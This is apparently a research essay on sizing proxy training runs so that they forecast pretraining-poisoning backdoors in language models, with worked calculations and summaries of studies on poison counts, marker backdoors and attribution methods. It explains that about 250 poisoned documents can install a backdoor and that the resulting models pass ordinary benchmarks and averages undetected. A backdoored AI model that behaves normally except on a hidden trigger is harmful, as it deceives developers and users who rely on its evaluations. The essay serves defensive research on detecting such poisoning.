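Random sampling cuts ordinary sources by the same factor as the poison. If code makes up 20% of a 260-billion-token dataset, a 12-billion-token proxy run uses 2.4 billion tokens of code instead of 52 billion. That is still enough for a small model to predict code better than one trained without any. The size of the benefit may differ in the full run, but the proxy still ranks the datasets with and without code correctly if code helps there too.

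Of 250 poisoned documents, about 12 would remain, too few for a backdoor. Suppose a developer compares the poisoned dataset with the same dataset without the poison. In the full run, the model trained on clean data would behave better on triggered prompts. Neither proxy model would have the backdoor, so the developer could only guess which dataset was better. The same method could rank every other pair of datasets correctly, so a success rate of 80%, or even 100%, on ordinary datasets would not reveal this failure.

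### Why an average barely registers a backdoor

A larger dose would not solve the problem of measurement. If a fraction f of the test text contains the trigger, then

change in average loss = f × (change on triggered text) + (1 − f) × (change on other text)

Suppose the test text is a random sample of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, which includes 250 poisoned documents. Poisoned text then makes up 0.00016% of the test text. Even if the loss on triggered text changed by 10, the average loss would change by only 0.000016. If code made up 20% of the test text and switching datasets changed the loss on code by 0.5, the average would change by 0.1, about 6,000 times as much.

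Standard benchmarks don't contain the attacker's trigger, so f is zero and only the second term remains. An attacker has strong reason to keep that term small. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the model to keep its normal behavior and abilities when the trigger is absent.

The poisoned agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* largely met that aim. In the main test, the attacker's command appeared in 0.0% of answers to prompts without the trigger, at every model size and after every stage of post-training. When the rare string was removed from triggered prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on general tests, so a developer using those tests to choose between the datasets would have had no reason to reject the poisoned one.

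Using the low learning rate that Wang and colleagues recommend doesn't solve the problem with poisoned data. Small runs at that rate rank datasets mainly by how well each dataset's average gradient matches the gradient on ordinary test text. A few hundred poisoned documents contribute very little to that average, and the test text doesn't include the behavior the model learns from them.

The successes with answer probabilities suggest that a more sensitive measure of the behavior the attacker wants could reveal a backdoor in the small model before it shows in the model's answers. The tester would have to know the trigger, and the sample would have to contain enough poison to leave some trace. Even then, there may be no early sign. Gu and colleagues found that the threshold for learning biographical facts appeared in the loss on biographies as well as in accuracy, and saw similar thresholds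 when they taught models to calculate the slope of a line. In these cases, a smoother measure didn't make the small model a useful guide to the larger one.

### A pretraining run with poison and other rare text

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) gives direct evidence that an average reveals little. To save compute, Bordt and Pawelczyk combined ten experiments in one pretraining run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. The experiments, which included learning invented facts, memorizing test answers and acquiring backdoors, together altered 1.8% of the training tokens. The poisoning experiment accounted for 235 million tokens, or about 0.11% of the total.

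The comparison model began with the same parameters and trained on the same batches, apart from the alterations. One of the backdoors made the altered model repeat its prompt when the trigger was present, and it worked. The averages were nearly the same:

| Measure | Unaltered model | Model with all ten experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 2.6088 | 2.6100 |
| Accuracy on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions | 55.51% | 55.15% |

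With 10,000 questions, each accuracy score has a sampling error of about half a point, so the 0.36-point difference could be chance. Even a real difference would reflect all ten experiments. The poisoning experiment alone used about 560 times as many tokens as there were in 250 documents from the gibberish study, so a dose near the threshold would be even harder to detect in these averages.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the same data changes with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt-repeating backdoor still worked in the smallest model, so a small model can reveal a backdoor if the dose is large enough and the tester uses the trigger. But the effects generally grew with model size. Smaller models answered fewer questions about the invented facts, and only the two larger models learned to solve mathematics problems from synthetic examples that made up 0.09%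 of the data.

Unlike the comparisons of whole datasets, these runs tested rare text at several model sizes. But none was a proportional proxy, because the researchers didn't cut the altered text to a small random sample for the smaller models. A developer therefore can't use the results to judge whether a run with 12 poisoned documents predicts one with 250.

### Why small runs cannot confirm their own forecasts

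König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, examine the reasoning behind proxy runs rather than testing new ones. They define the effect of a change to a training recipe as the average difference it makes to some result:

effect = E[result with the change] − E[result without it]

E is the average over random variation between runs. A proxy experiment measures this difference for a scaled-down recipe, but the developer wants to know it for the full one. Repeating the small experiment makes its estimate more precise, but doesn't show that the two differences are equal. König and colleagues conclude that proxy runs alone cannot show this and that someone has to check the prediction at a larger scale. Magnusson and colleagues could report a success rate only because they had also trained the 1-billion-parameter models.

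Small runs have been most successful at predicting average loss after pretraining. König and colleagues cite a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with 1,000 times less compute. They report mixed results for benchmark scores, and several cases in which a formula fitted to one mix of training data stopped working when the mix changed. If a behavior appears only above some scale, smaller runs cannot be used to study it.

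One advantage claimed for small models is that the experiment usually makes the same change and measures the same result as the full-scale run. With rare poison, both can easily differ. A proxy that reduces the poison in proportion to the dataset might add about 12 poisoned documents instead of 250. If the developer then looks at a benchmark average, they are no longer measuring the attack success rate. The forecast would be unreliable even if small and large models learned in exactly the same way.

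Fine-tuning a finished model instead of pretraining it again saves compute, but it can also change what an experiment measures. König and colleagues describe this problem in research on whether models reveal private training text. Researchers often fine-tune on the private text several times, although a model in pretraining may see it only once and then forget it. Fine-tuning therefore tends to overstate how much private text a model reveals. Results from a backdoor planted by fine-tuning could be similarly misleading about one planted early in pretraining, because the fine-tuned model has had less time to forget it.

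König and colleagues call for a check at a larger scale. The runs by Souly and colleagues provide it for the gibberish backdoor, but only up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens.

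## How to dose a proxy run so that its forecast carries over

A developer can deliberately preserve the poison count only with a list of the suspect documents, which lets them choose how many of those documents a proxy run contains. Without a list, they have only partial remedies.

### When the developer knows which documents are suspect

A developer may have a list of poisoned or suspect documents after planting the poison as a test, or after tracing suspect text to one contractor or website. Developers would obviously delete real poison before the full run, but their search may have missed some. It is therefore still useful to know how many documents of the same kind the full run could contain without the model acquiring the behavior.

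The simplest test is a pair of runs, one proportional and one count-preserving, with a run on clean data for comparison. The forecast depends on which of the two acquires the backdoor:

| Proportional proxy | Count-preserving proxy | Forecast for the full run |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | No backdoor | No backdoor under either rule |
| No backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor if the count governs, none if the share does |
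| Backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor under either rule |
| Backdoor | No backdoor | Unclear; chance, or a behavior that needs clean data |

These forecasts assume that model size makes no difference, which is true for only some behaviors. The top row also fails for a backdoor that needs clean data, because the backdoor may not appear in either proxy.

When the two proxies disagree, the developer can't tell from them alone which rule is right. With a shrink factor of 21.7, the count-preserving proxy has about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the proportional one, and they make up about 22 times as large a share of its data, so either the count or the share could explain the difference. To find out which, the developer has to vary the count and the amount of clean data separately.

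### A small grid of counts and dataset sizes

A reasonable start is a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens, with 60, 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 poisoned documents and three random seeds for each count. Compared with one full run of 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, these 15 runs cost

15 × (600 million × 12 billion) / (13 billion × 260 billion) ≈ 0.032

or about 3%. They locate the threshold at one dataset size. Repeating the three counts nearest the threshold with 6 billion and 24 billion tokens costs roughly another 5% and shows whether the threshold moves. A developer with only 250 suspect documents can test lower counts by leaving some out, but can go higher only by repeating documents, which may not work as well as adding new ones.

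Suppose that 250 is the smallest count that works at 12 billion tokens. The smallest working count at the other sizes then depends on the rule:

| Training tokens | Count governs | Share governs | Behavior needs clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 250 | 125 | more than 250 |
| 12 billion | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 24 billion | 250 | 500 | less than 250 |

If every count works, or none does, the grid cannot separate the rules and the developer has to try lower or higher doses.

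A grid this coarse still leaves a wide forecast. If 125 documents fail and 250 work at both 6 billion and 24 billion tokens, the threshold could have as much as halved or doubled between the two sizes. If the threshold T scales with training tokens D as T ∝ D^a, then a could be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Extended to 260 billion tokens, that range puts the threshold between about 40 and 820 documents. If success depended on the poisoned share of the data instead, the threshold would be between about 2,700 and 5,400 documents. The grid can therefore distinguish a near-constant count from a constant share, even though it can't give a precise threshold.

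Souly and colleagues ran the nearest tested version, with poison counts of 100, 250 and 500. Their 600-million-parameter runs covered the same fourfold range of dataset sizes, and on their own show only that *a* is below about 0.66. The tighter limit of 0.3 came from comparing the smallest model's runs on 12 billion tokens with the largest model's on 260 billion, a 22-fold range. A developer with compute to spare may therefore learn more from adding one much larger dataset than from testing more poison counts at the same dataset sizes.

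Three seeds give weak evidence near a threshold, where the outcome is partly luck. If a dose produces the backdoor in half of all runs, three runs will all give the same result a quarter of the time. Even if all three produce the backdoor, the true success rate could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer should first add seeds at the poison counts on either side of the threshold.

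König and colleagues argue that small runs can't confirm the forecasts made from them, so the grid needs one check at a larger scale. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens takes about 2.4% of the full run's compute. Suppose the threshold at 12 billion tokens lies between 125 and 250 poisoned documents. If the threshold depends on their share of the data, it rises to between about 420 and 830 documents at 40 billion tokens, and a model trained with 400 should stay clean. If it depends on their number instead, that model should acquire the backdoor.

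For a behavior that needs clean data, the developer can try another proxy, which keeps the suspect documents and all the clean documents that resemble them, and shrinks only unrelated text. Fine-tuning results from Clarke and colleagues suggest how much the choice of clean documents matters. In one mixture, the model answered 33.6% of triggered prompts in German. Replacing half of the clean number lists with general instruction data lowered the rate to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on the data's source, and replacing all of the lists lowered it to zero. They did not test pretraining, where it is harder to tell which clean documents resemble the poison.

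### Keeping similar documents together

When nobody knows which documents are poisoned, the developer can sample whole websites or whole clusters of similar text instead of single documents. This helps little if the developer runs only one proxy. If one cluster held all the poison, a proxy with a shrink factor of 21.7 would miss it about 95% of the time.

The method becomes more useful if the developer divides the entire dataset into s groups of clusters and trains one proxy on each group. One of those proxies must then contain the whole cluster. Each proxy costs about 1/s² as much as the full run when the model shrinks along with the data, so all s of them cost

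s × 1/s² = 1/s

of the full run, or a little under 5% in this example. The proxy with the poison also has the clean documents most like it, which would help to expose a backdoor that needs them.

None of the experiments on poison counts tried this. It would not help if the poison were spread evenly over all the groups, because each proxy would then get about 12 of 250 documents, as with ordinary random sampling. For example, poisoned comments on many unrelated websites would not stay together if the developer grouped text by site. A model trained on a few clusters is also a poor guide to the general quality of the dataset, so developers would have to do these runs in addition to the usual proxies. Randomly sampling a smaller fixed fraction instead would be a weak safeguard, because someone could design data with that fraction in mind.

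### Keeping flagged documents at full count

Data attribution methods estimate which training examples contributed to a model's behavior. A developer could run one on the full dataset, keep every document it flags, and sample the rest at random. If the method flags a fraction h of the poisoned documents, the proxy contains on average

β × (h + (1 − h)/s)

of them. The next table uses the example of 250 poisoned documents, a shrink factor of 21.7 and a threshold of 250. The detection rates are invented.

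| Poison flagged | Average poison count in the proxy | Poison counts the proxy would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 250 to 5,400 |
| 10% | 35 | 250 to 1,800 |
| 50% | 131 | 250 to 480 |
| 90% | 226 | 250 to 280 |

Even a mediocre method would greatly narrow the missed range. False alarms also do less harm here than in a filter that deletes data. If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, 260 billion tokens is about 155 million documents. If one in a thousand of them were wrongly flagged, those documents would take up only about 2% of the proxy's 12 billion tokens.

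Flagging the documents takes the most compute. Many attribution methods use gradients, and computing just one gradient per document with the 600-million-parameter model means processing all 260 billion tokens, which takes about as much compute as 22 proxy runs.

A recent test case used the phantom transfer data, in which a student model picks up an attitude from answers that never state it. Draganov and colleagues had found that this poison could not be filtered out even with exact knowledge of how it was made. In November 2026, *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, reported that a method called GradDiff could identify the hidden trait without prior knowledge of what to look for. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, GradDiff produced the labels British spelling, devotional language, US politics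 and Soviet history for teachers that favored the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin, respectively.

The study also tested how well several methods could pick out the documents that mattered most. There were 4,000 poisoned answers for each target, each with a clean counterpart. The researchers replaced 1% of the poisoned answers, or about 40, and measured how often the retrained student mentioned the target:

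| How they chose the 1% to replace | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| A language model as judge | 54% |
| MAGIC, an existing attribution method | 37% |
| SwapMagic, their new method | 31% |

Halving the effect by changing 40 documents is impressive, but those documents came from a set already known to be poisoned, and SwapMagic relied on having a clean counterpart for each. The result therefore doesn't show that the method could find 250 poisoned documents among 155 million. According to Barlark, the researchers describe the methods as slow and expensive to run, consider phantom transfer an unrealistically easy test, and got negative first results in more realistic settings. Phantom transfer also probably depends on the share of poisoned data. If so, a proxy that kept all the flagged documents would have too high a dose of poison.

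Results are also discouraging for behavior that nobody planted. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee used many attribution methods to search the fine-tuning data of OLMo, an open model, for the examples behind habits such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the flagged examples and retraining often changed the behavior very little. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports similar trouble with fine-tuning data and considers seven possible explanations. If removing the flagged documents leaves a behavior nearly unchanged, keeping them all in a proxy is unlikely to restore the full dose.

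Retraining is therefore the way to check any list of flagged documents. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes doing this for a harmful behavior that arose on its own during OLMo 2's preference training. The researchers ranked the training pairs by their estimated contribution to the behavior, either removed the top 30,000 or swapped the preferred and rejected answers in them, and then repeated that stage of training.

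### Harmless markers at known doses

A developer can also plant several harmless backdoors, here called markers, in both the proxy and the full run. Each has its own trigger and an easily recognized behavior, such as replying with a fixed nonsense word. Five markers, with document counts roughly doubling from 60 to 1,000, need fewer than 2,000 documents in total, or about 0.001% of 260 billion tokens. Testing each trigger then shows roughly how many documents a marker needs to take hold in each run.

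The developer could use markers to measure how sensitive a proxy is. If a proportional proxy shows no sign of a marker planted in 1,000 documents of the full dataset, it can't be expected to reveal a similar attack of that size. If the developer adds the markers before removing duplicates and filtering, they can also measure how much planted text gets through by counting the marked documents that remain.

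The separate parts of this proposal have some support. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested backdoors alongside nine other experiments in one pretraining run, and Clarke and colleagues taught a single model five backdoors at once, each linking a different name to a different language. But neither experiment used markers to calibrate a proxy against a full run.

The markers might interfere with each other, since they all alter the same parameters. Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a test for such interactions that continues training an existing checkpoint before the main run, and found them negligible among their ten experiments. König and colleagues still regard interference as a central threat to this kind of design. They also cite one case in which planted test data lowered a model's accuracy by up to 5%, and another in which the effect was negligible.

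Some triggers are easier to learn than others, so if each dose has only one trigger, the developer can't separate the effect of the dose from that of the trigger. Proxy runs are small enough to repeat, so the developer can rotate the triggers among the doses from run to run. The full run happens only once, so each dose in it needs several triggers.

Bordt and Pawelczyk used another technique that could reduce the number of runs needed. Every 1,000 gradient steps, they tested the model on a set of invented facts and adjusted how often those facts appeared in later training data. By the end, the model assigned the correct answers an average probability of 0.05, against a target of 0.08. A similar procedure could add marker documents until the marker starts to work, which would give a rough threshold from one run.

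The full run's markers give their final result only after the developer has paid for the run, so they mainly improve the next forecast. They also calibrate the forecast only for behaviors about as hard to learn as the markers themselves. 250 documents were enough to teach gibberish but had no effect in the agents trained to run an attacker's command, so a nonsense-word marker could make a proxy look far more sensitive to the second kind of attack than it is.

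### Resuming a large model's training

A developer who has a checkpoint of a large model can continue training it on data that includes poison, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia. This avoids shrinking the model and keeps the effect of its earlier clean training. They trained for 300 batches, or about 630 million tokens. That took roughly 0.2% of the compute of Pythia's original run, and less than training a 600-million-parameter proxy on 12 billion tokens.

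The method requires more than the model's parameters, so Souly and colleagues also restored the optimizer's saved state, which records recent gradients, and kept the original batch size of 1,024 passages. When they repeated their comparison of three checkpoints using each checkpoint's original learning rate, installing the backdoor took about the same number of batches, though results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

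The main weakness is that the poisoned documents are much closer together in the proxy run than in the full run. A full run with 250 poisoned documents, 260 billion tokens and Pythia's batch size has about one poisoned document every 500 gradient steps. A proxy run that fits all 250 into 300 steps has almost one per step, so the model has far less time to forget between them. The developer can measure some of the forgetting by training on clean data afterwards, but that still differs from learning the backdoor slowly.

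Testing a model immediately after poisoning can also mislead. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on entirely poisoned batches, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes also made the model switch to German. Further clean training largely removed that fault, while the backdoor itself faded slowly. A detection method that relied on similar phrases would therefore look better on the freshly poisoned model than on the finished one.

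Souly and colleagues found that the poison count determined whether the attack worked, both in resumed training and in pretraining from scratch. But they used the German backdoor in resumed training and the gibberish backdoor in pretraining from scratch, so they did not test whether the two methods give the same threshold for the same behavior. A developer who resumes training also needs a suitable checkpoint, either from an earlier model or from a full run already under way.

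### What else to match and report

Even with the right number of poisoned documents, a proxy run can deliver them differently from the full run. The next table assumes 250 poisoned documents and compares Pythia's batch size, about 2.1 million tokens, with one 21.7 times smaller.

| | Full run | Proxy, same batch size | Proxy, smaller batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 260 billion | 12 billion | 12 billion |
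| Gradient steps | 124,000 | 5,700 | 124,000 |
| Steps that include poison | 250 | 245 | 250 |
| Average steps between poisoned documents | 500 | 23 | 500 |
| Average tokens between poisoned documents | 1 billion | 48 million | 48 million |

Shrinking the batch by the same factor as the dataset keeps the number of steps the same. If the learning rate and weight decay also stay the same, it preserves τ, which Bergsma and colleagues use to measure a model's memory.

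The drawback of the smaller batch is that a poisoned passage has more influence on the update, because it is one of about 47 passages instead of one of 1,024. Chang and colleagues found that models trained with smaller batches learned more from each exposure and forgot faster, so the two effects may not cancel. The published poisoning experiments don't show which of the two proxies would forecast better. Running the most important doses with both batch sizes would show whether the forecast depends on that choice.

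Many papers make such comparisons impossible. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on poisoned fine-tuning often gives only the poison share. For someone else to judge whether a result applies to a larger run, a report should include:

- the poison count beside the poison share, in both documents and tokens;
- the number of different poisoned documents and how many times the model trained on each;
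- the batch size, the number of gradient steps that included poison, and the number of poisoned examples in each of those batches;
- the learning rate, how it changed, and its value when the model met the poison;
- how the developer drew the sample, whether by document, file or website;
- the model's size, its total training tokens, and every later training stage completed before the test;
- success rates for triggered prompts, ordinary prompts and near-miss phrases, with the number of attempts per prompt and the result for every seed.

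If the full model will go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the proxy should too, and the report should cover those stages. Testing the proxy before and after them shows whether they expose, weaken or strengthen the backdoor.

### A correct dose and an unknown trigger

None of these methods helps if the tester never sets off the behavior. A proxy could have the right dose, acquire the backdoor and still pass every test that lacks the trigger. Guessing is very unlikely to find an arbitrary trigger phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, so a million random guesses would have about a 1 in 125 million chance of including the right one.

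Researchers have tried to get around this by reconstructing likely triggers from the model or by searching its input for improbable strings. Souly and colleagues point out that such a search can raise false alarms because ordinary text contains many oddities. It would also help little against a trigger that looks normal, such as a company's name in a file path.

Methods that work on a model's internal activity have not removed the need to know the trigger either. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters using activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A pattern derived from general questions, which required no knowledge of the backdoor, worked no better than random patterns. A pattern derived from the trigger worked better, but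 a tester who has the trigger can test for the backdoor by typing it in.
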